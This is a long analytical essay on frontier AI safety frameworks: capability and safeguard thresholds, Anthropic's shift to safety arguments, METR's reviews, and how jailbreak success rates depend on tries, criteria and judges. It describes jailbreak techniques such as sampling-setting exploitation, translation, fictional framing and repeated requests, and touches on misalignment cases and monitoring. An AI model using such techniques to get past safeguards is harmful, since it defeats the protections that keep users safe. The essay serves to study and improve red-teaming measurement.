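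An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals, 20 attempts would give about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. This figure doesn't estimate the real danger, because attempts are not independent, a reply that isn't a refusal may be useless, and OpenAI adds other protections, such as programs that screen for misuse and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber functions. But without a threshold for all the layers together, testers can report how many attacks worked and still not know whether the safeguards have failed. The pharmacy's testers would know, because their policy sets a limit for the complete assistant.

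OpenAI may well have had figures, since its framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the public can't check results against figures it hasn't seen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that the framework's passages on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

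The rule for Critical models has a similar weakness. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. On 1 September, it said the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing the most dangerous attacks and quickly contain unauthorized actions by the model itself. These phrases don't specify how much protection meets the standard, so an outsider would have trouble judging whether OpenAI kept to its rule.

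The capability threshold still led OpenAI to tighten its security before it was certain that Astra was Critical, and to delay parts of the model's development and release. Capability thresholds seem to work better as warnings than as tests of whether the danger has passed.

Developers have some reason not to publish a fixed refusal rate. The rate depends on the attacks in the test, and a company could raise it to 99 per cent by adding easy ones. Google DeepMind also points out that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards a future model will need, so it may choose them only when the model reaches a threshold. This is a good reason to postpone choosing the safeguards, but a weaker reason to leave open how well they must work, because a company can decide that after choosing them and before the final round of attacks. The required refusal rate would need to come with a description of the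 attackers, as in the pharmacy's policy.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute a particular score.

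Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall. The table shows what such a company would score in each of the four areas.

| Area | Median company (per cent) | Best practices combined (per cent) |
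|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 | 75 |
| Risk treatment | 21 | 54 |
| Risk identification | 16 | 47 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17 | 39 |

Thresholds are part of risk analysis and evaluation, the area where even the imaginary company does worst. Here, Stelling and colleagues expect a company to state how much risk it accepts and to match each level of danger with a measurable level of protection. For example, a company might decide that a model able to break into a well-defended network needs safeguards that withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack. It would use a risk model to show why that is enough, and would pause if the safeguards fell short.

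Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it accepts. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. A company can't calculate how well its safeguards must work if it hasn't defined acceptable risk, which is probably why numerical requirements for safeguards are missing too.

Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The frameworks thus tend to lack both the measurable limits that supporters of written policies want and the open-ended search that critics of those policies want.

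These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and mostly record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The benchmark is also partly the team's own, since it follows an earlier proposal led by co-author Siméon Campos. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The table supports this for thresholds, where no company has come close to meeting the criteria. The field's youth is a poor excuse for low governance scores, because companies could score far higher by copying one another.

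California's SB-53 may give companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and it is easier to prove that a company missed a refusal rate of 95 per cent than that it failed to minimize a risk "sufficiently".

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements appear in 12 company policies. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Eight set conditions for halting development, nine address how often to evaluate models, and only seven cover how testers should draw out a model's full abilities. All 12 cover accountability and policy updates. METR does not list xAI's policy, one of the 12, among those that cover halting development, evaluation frequency or drawing out abilities.

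Companies look more alike in the counts than in the ratings. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both counted as having conditions for a halt, but outsiders would struggle to say exactly when either company would have to stop.

### The dispute over marginal risk

To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a company has to decide what to compare it with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, or consider only the marginal risk that its model adds to what is available now, including competitors' models.

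Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by comparison with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, however, it may compare the model with other public models. If those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the added risk "likely low", so a model can cross the threshold and still be acceptable to release.

OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is more restrictive than that description, since OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep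 its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Developers have a serious argument for comparing themselves with competitors. If criminals can already download a model that writes attack code, withholding an equally capable one prevents little crime and keeps it from people who would use it to find and repair flaws. The forum adds that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a company may be unable to keep to one without industry-wide standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

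But small increases add up, as Ziosi and colleagues warned. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack is 2 per cent before any of these models exist, and each company accepts an increase of 0.2 percentage points over what is already available. If ten releases each add the full amount, the chance doubles to 4 per cent, even though every company kept to its limit. If the companies had measured the increase from the original 2 per cent instead, the second release would have exceeded the limit. The forum acknowledges this problem, which it calls "risk creep". Models that are close substitutes would add less, since criminals gain little from a second copy of the same ability.

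OpenAI's conditions slow risk creep but don't prevent it, because many small increases in risk can add up even if none is meaningful by itself. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer, which makes its minimum depend on the least careful competitor. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when several companies measure risk against their competitors.

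Companies could keep the marginal comparison and also publish an estimate of risk relative to a fixed date. The marginal estimate would show how much one company could reduce risk by holding back, and the second would show how much total risk had risen since that date. Both would be rough, but a steady rise in total risk would at least be visible.

The marginal argument also creates more work for red teams, because a company that claims to be better protected than a competitor has to attack both systems with the same methods, effort and success criterion. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make such comparisons easier.

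## Safety arguments in place of pre-set thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe certain model abilities in advance and set consequences for them. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind but has since moved partly away from it. It now holds that nobody can specify far ahead which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which protections will be enough. It says developers should instead make a reasoned argument, similar to a safety case, that the risk is contained, and that outsiders should check it.

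Suppose the pharmacy chain wants its assistant to read prescription records and warn customers about drugs that are unsafe to take together. The chain's policy sets no limit for this use because nobody had thought of it. The chief pharmacist could instead write an argument that the use is safe because the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's record, it takes its warnings from a published database, and a pharmacist confirms each one. Red teamers would try to find flaws in each step, and an outside expert would judge whether the argument still held. The chain would not have to guess a numerical limit, but it would also have no rule for how serious the flaws must be to stop the launch.

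### From if-then rules to arguments

Anthropic (2026) describes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone use biology to make dangerous weapons, for example, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, that the company also committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

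Anthropic loosened its testing rules well before it gave up the levels. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0, from October 2024, stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to overreaction, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them first.

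A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later, the company decided that these abilities did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It may have changed the threshold because of something it had learned, or because it would soon have had to apply the safeguards. The changelog contains no test results that would help an outsider decide which.

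In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers, programs that screen requests and replies for dangerous content. The company was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold and acted as a precaution. It says the policy led it to build better classifiers, so in this case a pre-set threshold did affect what a developer did.

In the same month, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The argument is plausible, but the company relaxed the requirement in the month it had to meet it.

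### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In its explanation of version 3.0, it reports that capability levels fixed in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its main example is biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either, because they measure knowledge and not practical help. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic calls this uncertainty about risk the "zone of ambiguity".

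Anthropic acted on its own threshold in May 2025 despite the ambiguity. The policy was also meant to persuade governments and competitors to act when a model crossed a threshold. The ambiguity mainly damaged this second purpose, because saying that a model may have crossed a threshold is not persuasive.

Competition is a bigger reason why Anthropic dropped commitments. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic fears that careful developers would fall behind careless ones, and it adds that the careful ones would then lose their ability to do safety research. One company may also be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have defined the upper levels loosely enough to be sure of complying,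 but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it drops the commitment to pause. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic turned the stronger security it had promised for later models into a recommendation, but it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

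### Thresholds that call for an argument

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, still contains four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument", and separately states what it will do itself.

| Threshold | What the strong argument should show | What Anthropic plans to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
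| A model replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | The same, even for well-funded groups | Extend those protections to more uses, and share warning signs with policymakers |
| AI systems have enough access and ability to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | The systems will not carry out such sabotage | Describe the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the remaining risk in public reports |
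| AI automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Neither users, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development, test Claude's behaviour and improve internal red teaming |

The first argument will probably require a strong case that attackers can't reliably keep getting past the safeguards, and red-team results would be part of the evidence. The policy does not specify how many jailbreaks would defeat that case. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should probably decide which arguments are adequate.

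A duty to argue that a model is safe is stricter than a threshold when tests are inconclusive. The company cannot carry on because it has no argument that the model is safe, whereas a threshold would require it to act only if tests showed danger. But Anthropic does not promise to meet this duty in all circumstances. For models above the research threshold, it commits to delays in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument, for as long as the lead lasts. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

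Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a safety argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight numbered claims. These include claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with evidence about earlier models, its training methods and its tests. It also lists ways in which it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. A reviewer can accept one claim and reject another, which is impossible if the company announces only that a model is below a threshold.

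### A numerical test for AI-driven research

The research threshold is the only one of the four with a numerical test. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to reach it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would normally expect, and at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In that case, much of the doubling must also plausibly be due to automation, and further acceleration must seem likely.

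Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years in one give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

A doubling in the rate of AI progress is a late warning sign. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates very roughly that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to sustain that doubled rate, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and new ideas become harder to find. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in its work on this question.

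Anthropic's old policy included an earlier warning threshold, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped this threshold. Anthropic revised the remaining threshold in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

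### The November determination

Anthropic was already close to the threshold in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

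METR then spent eleven weeks examining the question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

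The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval. The pharmacy chain compares its limits with the upper bound, so it would treat the threshold as crossed. A company that wanted proof that the threshold had been crossed would use the lower bound and continue. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which bound to use.

There may be stronger evidence that the public can't see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded from the published assessment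 that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the policy included the words "or expect", Anthropic could declare the threshold met while the measurements were still uncertain. A less willing company could use the same wording to wait, because outsiders can't easily check what a company expects.

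Meeting the threshold brought the plans in the last row of the table into force, but it did not automatically require Anthropic to halt anything. Outside review is compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model above the threshold. The policy leaves unclear whether any existing model counts as above the threshold when the threshold is met by expectation.

### The pause in releases

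In the 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays, two of which some news reports conflated. One was to training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from model development to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The other was to the general release of new frontier models it had already trained, which Anthropic paused until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

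Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes another measure that bears directly on AI-driven research, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones.

The delays came within three weeks of the determination, but Amodei presented such measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he was proposing. The release pause works much like a safeguard threshold, since Anthropic had a standard, found its classifiers fell short of it, and held models back. But Amodei's statement contains no figure for that standard, so outsiders can't tell when the pause should end.

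Anthropic had already held back a model for longer. The Chinese-language article *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Amodei's public reply in October to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had accused the company of racing to build superintelligence and quietly changing its safety commitments. Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026 but did not offer it to the public until June, because its safeguards against cyberattacks were not ready. In the meantime, a few partners used it to strengthen their defences.

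None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, and version 3.0 had removed the subject from the policy altogether. So Anthropic gave up four months of sales over a danger for which its policy set no limit. This is good evidence that a company can restrain itself without a pre-set threshold, but it also means nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy.

### Broken commitments and self-graded arguments

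Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk but justifies deployment anyway will attract less attention. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought the commitment was binding, though a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

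They nevertheless came to prefer the change to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The November determination fits this explanation, since Anthropic declared a threshold met on uncertain evidence when doing so no longer obliged it to stop.

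A more lasting problem is that Anthropic judges its own arguments. It sets its goals, assesses its progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework. Outside reviewers such as METR can check the evidence and add their own. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied in part on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone.

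In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The strength of monitoring matters for later models, because limited ability will be the first part of the argument to fail as models improve.

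A reviewer's power is limited, however. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not veto or redact anything. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a reviewer cannot stop a release, though it can embarrass them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will accept large costs for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he interpreted the company's October filing as meaning that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. That interpretation was too strong, since Anthropic delayed a training run on its own a month later, but a delay of about six weeks is weak evidence of how it would respond if a competitor were overtaking it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential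 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he praised Anthropic for opening its data to METR and suggested that Congress should want to see the unredacted report.

Anthropic has answered some of these criticisms by giving outsiders more access. Johnson says METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. For the required reviews, the policy excludes organisations with a financial stake in Anthropic and lets reviewers publish their concerns as long as they reveal no confidential information. Amodei also points to the revenue and commercial lead the company has given up. The Mythos delay supports his argument, but the decision to delay depended on the judgment of the company's current leaders.

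### Whether a threshold binds once a model reaches it

The case for pre-set thresholds depends on companies following them even when it is against their interests. If they usually do, replacing thresholds with safety arguments removes an effective restraint. But if a company rewrites a threshold as soon as it becomes inconvenient, a safety argument in which the company acknowledges the remaining risk is more useful to the public than a promise it will not keep.

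The events of May 2025 don't settle this, because Anthropic could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. Cases are informative when a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards aren't ready and a competitor is close. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it faced such a case under the old rules. OpenAI's partial pause of its work on Astra in August 2026 comes closer, but it is a single case, and the rule behind it was vague.

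A useful record would cover every threshold that a major developer's model reached. It would give the threshold's wording when tests first suggested the model had crossed it, the date the developer declared the crossing, and any change to the wording in between. It would also show whether the safeguards were ready and how long the developer held the model back. Thresholds constrain developers if, when safeguards weren't ready, developers mostly waited rather than rewording the rule, using an exception or delaying the declaration.

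Safety arguments should be tested the same way, by checking how often a reviewer found an argument inadequate before a release and whether the company then waited. METR's review of the February report can't count as such a case, because METR published it in May, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

To compile this record, outsiders would need to see companies' internal dates and drafts. Published reports are not enough, since readers of Anthropic's August report could not have known how close its private estimate was to two.

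## What counts as a failure when no policy defines it

A company comparing test results with a threshold and a reviewer checking a safety argument both need to know which attacks succeeded. If nobody has defined success, the testers will still produce a success rate, because the judge returns a verdict on every reply even without a rule to apply. Supporters of writing the policy first consider that rate nearly meaningless. Critics can answer that people recognize a dangerous reply when they see one, so a definition would change the wording of the results more than the results themselves.

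If the definition of failure matters, applying a different one to the same set of replies should change the failure rate, the ranking of systems or the decision to launch. Otherwise, all three should stay roughly the same.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own probability accurately. They use the example of a trial in which 65 per cent of patients survive with a new treatment and 40 per cent with the old one. Doctors could infer very little about future patients from those figures if the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and after three in the other.

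The threat model specifies the probability in three parts. The success criterion determines which replies count as failures. The distribution of attack goals covers what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions include the attackers' resources, knowledge and access.

The pharmacy chain's policy defines the success criterion and, in its entry on attackers and access, most of the conditions. It defines only part of the distribution, because it lists the kinds of harm but not how often attackers pursue each. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts to get a dose succeed, as do 9 per cent of attempts to make the assistant swear. If testers make equal numbers of both, they will measure an overall success rate of 5 per cent. If nine in ten of their attempts concern doses, they will measure 1.8 per cent for the same assistant.

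*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a similar problem with a bank's chatbot and proposes separate rates for attacks about banking and attacks about other subjects. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a system may have a higher rate for crime than for hate speech only because the testers wrote easier prompts about crime.

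### One try against 392

According to its inventors, a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an older method, GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. GCG adds to the request a string of characters that a program has optimised to prevent a refusal.

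Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two methods had very different numbers of chances. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers tried 49 settings and drew eight replies with each, which made 392 replies per request. A scoring program picked the most promising one, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted it. For GCG, they drew a single reply at the end of the optimisation. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 392 tries is:

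1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

The same weakness would therefore count as a 98 per cent success rate under one procedure and 1 per cent under the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the experiment again. With a single try, the success rate stayed at about 20 per cent under nearly all settings, but with 49 tries it rose with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. To see why, suppose that at a low temperature two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is then 20 per cent however many times the testers try. If each of the ten succeeds a fifth of the time at a higher temperature, the rate is still 20 per cent for a single try but almost 100 per cent after 49.

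Repeating a plain request can rival elaborate attacks. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with around 50 tries per request, against a baseline that sent the plain request once. On one of the safest models in that study, the best jailbreak scored 88 per cent and most of the others less than 60. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to the same model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different judges.

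Some of those successes may also be nonsense that the judge mistook for help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests to the same model at a more ordinary temperature. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, a search for refusal phrases found at least one success for 100 per cent of the requests, a trained classifier for 80 per cent, and an AI model with scoring rules for 50 per cent. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated the share at about 42 per cent. Some replies that the automated judges had accepted were incoherent text containing words from the request. Repeated requests do seem to get past this model's refusals, but the measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

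The researchers needed a rule about the number of tries to prevent the misleading comparison of 89 and 31 per cent. A definition of harm would not have prevented it, because they used the same judge for both methods. The pharmacy chain's policy has such a rule, under which all messages in pursuit of the same dose count as one attempt and attackers get two hours. But a program can send far more messages in two hours than a person can, so the chain should also set a maximum number of messages.

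### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues also reported that attacks succeeded on more than 80 per cent of requests about political activities, although OpenAI's usage policy prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the policy. They concluded that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless.

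Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something instead of telling it to. One asks whether it can help produce many social media posts for a political campaign. In the published example, the model asked for more details and wrote no posts, which broke no rule. Another asks for campaign phone scripts. The policy prohibited campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", so a generic script might be acceptable. The one clear violation would be advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which the model refused to give.

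The pharmacy could make the same mistake. If a parent asks, "Can you tell me how much of this my daughter can take?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, how old is she?", a program that searches for refusals will record a successful attack. Under the chain's criterion, the assistant has not failed yet, because it has not given a dose.

This is good evidence that the definition of failure can change a result, since a rate of more than 80 per cent cannot be a rate of policy violations if most of the requests might not lead to one. It is also evidence that having a policy is not enough. OpenAI had one, but seven of the ten requests were still borderline because the policy was meant for users rather than for judging replies. For example, it prohibited "facilitating" political campaigning but left unclear whether a vague list of steps would count.

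### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with a precise criterion, the judge will misapply it sometimes. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If each request gets one reply, the rate that testers should expect to measure is:

measured rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

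Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. Their figures fit a judge that catches 76 per cent of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, while for the second system it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30:

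First system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

Second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The second system looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe and the testers used the same judge for both.

False alarms matter most when a system rarely fails, as the pharmacy assistant should. Even if the judge wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless replies, the measured rate would be about 100 times the chain's limit. In principle, the chain can correct for this by solving the equation for the true rate:

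true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the measured rate is 3 per cent and the judge has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the true rate is about 1.1 per cent. But if the false-positive rate is really 3 per cent, the true rate is zero. The correction therefore works only if the chain knows its judge's error rates very precisely, and the chain has to measure them again when the assistant changes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

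Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak's measured success rate with a rule-based judge was 24 per cent of requests to a Claude Haiku model and 40 per cent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues found even larger differences when they tested eight attacks on three small open models. For three of the attacks and for the plain requests, the table gives the percentage of 150 cases (50 requests to each model) that each judge counted as successes.

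| Attack | Search for refusal phrases | Trained classifier | AI model with scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Setting the request in a science-fiction story | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Rewriting the request to be persuasive | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Plain request | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A program that searches for refusals finds none in these replies, even though they tell the attacker nothing new.

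The models were small, and the researchers did not check the judges against independent human labels. The third judge, an AI model, had also written the persuasive prompts, so its high score for them may be biased. The translation result is harder to dismiss because anyone who reads those replies can see that they contain no help.

### Which judges come closest to people

Two judges may disagree because they apply different definitions or because one of them is wrong. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The most accurate, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers them. It matched the human labels on 92.3 per cent of the first set and 95.2 per cent of the second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, matched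 them on 85.5 per cent of the second set.

An overall rate can look right even when many of the verdicts are wrong. People labelled 73 of the 330 replies in the second set as successful attacks. Mu's percentages imply that JailbreakBench's judge flagged 85, including only 55 of those 73. The judge's rate would be 26 per cent, fairly close to the human rate of 22 per cent, because its misses offset many of its false alarms. But a team that used these verdicts to decide what to fix would waste effort on 30 harmless replies and overlook 18 harmful ones.

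Structured judges did better in this comparison, but that doesn't show that JADES is the best choice for a pharmacy. Its developers also created the first set of replies, and they may have applied the same idea of success to both. That probably doesn't fully explain its results, because JADES did equally well on the other set, which came from the developers of a competing judge.

### How far human raters disagree

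Human labels are an imperfect standard because people disagree. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), raters had criteria for what was safe or unsafe but still did not all agree on 274 of about 1,000 replies. In 151 of those, two of the three raters chose safe and the third unsafe, or the reverse.

Researchers often report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people applying a written rubric agreed on 88.9 per cent of replies, a kappa of 0.76. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two experienced annotators used written guidelines to judge whether replies were dangerous, with a kappa of 0.66 on the 45 replies they both rated. Under the guidelines, a reply could discuss a danger as long as it did not recommend it, a distinction that the automated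 judges repeatedly missed.

Agreement also varies with the type of prompt. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, an AI judge and human annotators agreed more on harmful instructions (a kappa of 0.71) than on tricky or ambiguous prompts (0.56). The higher agreement where harm is obvious partly supports the critics of defining failures in advance.

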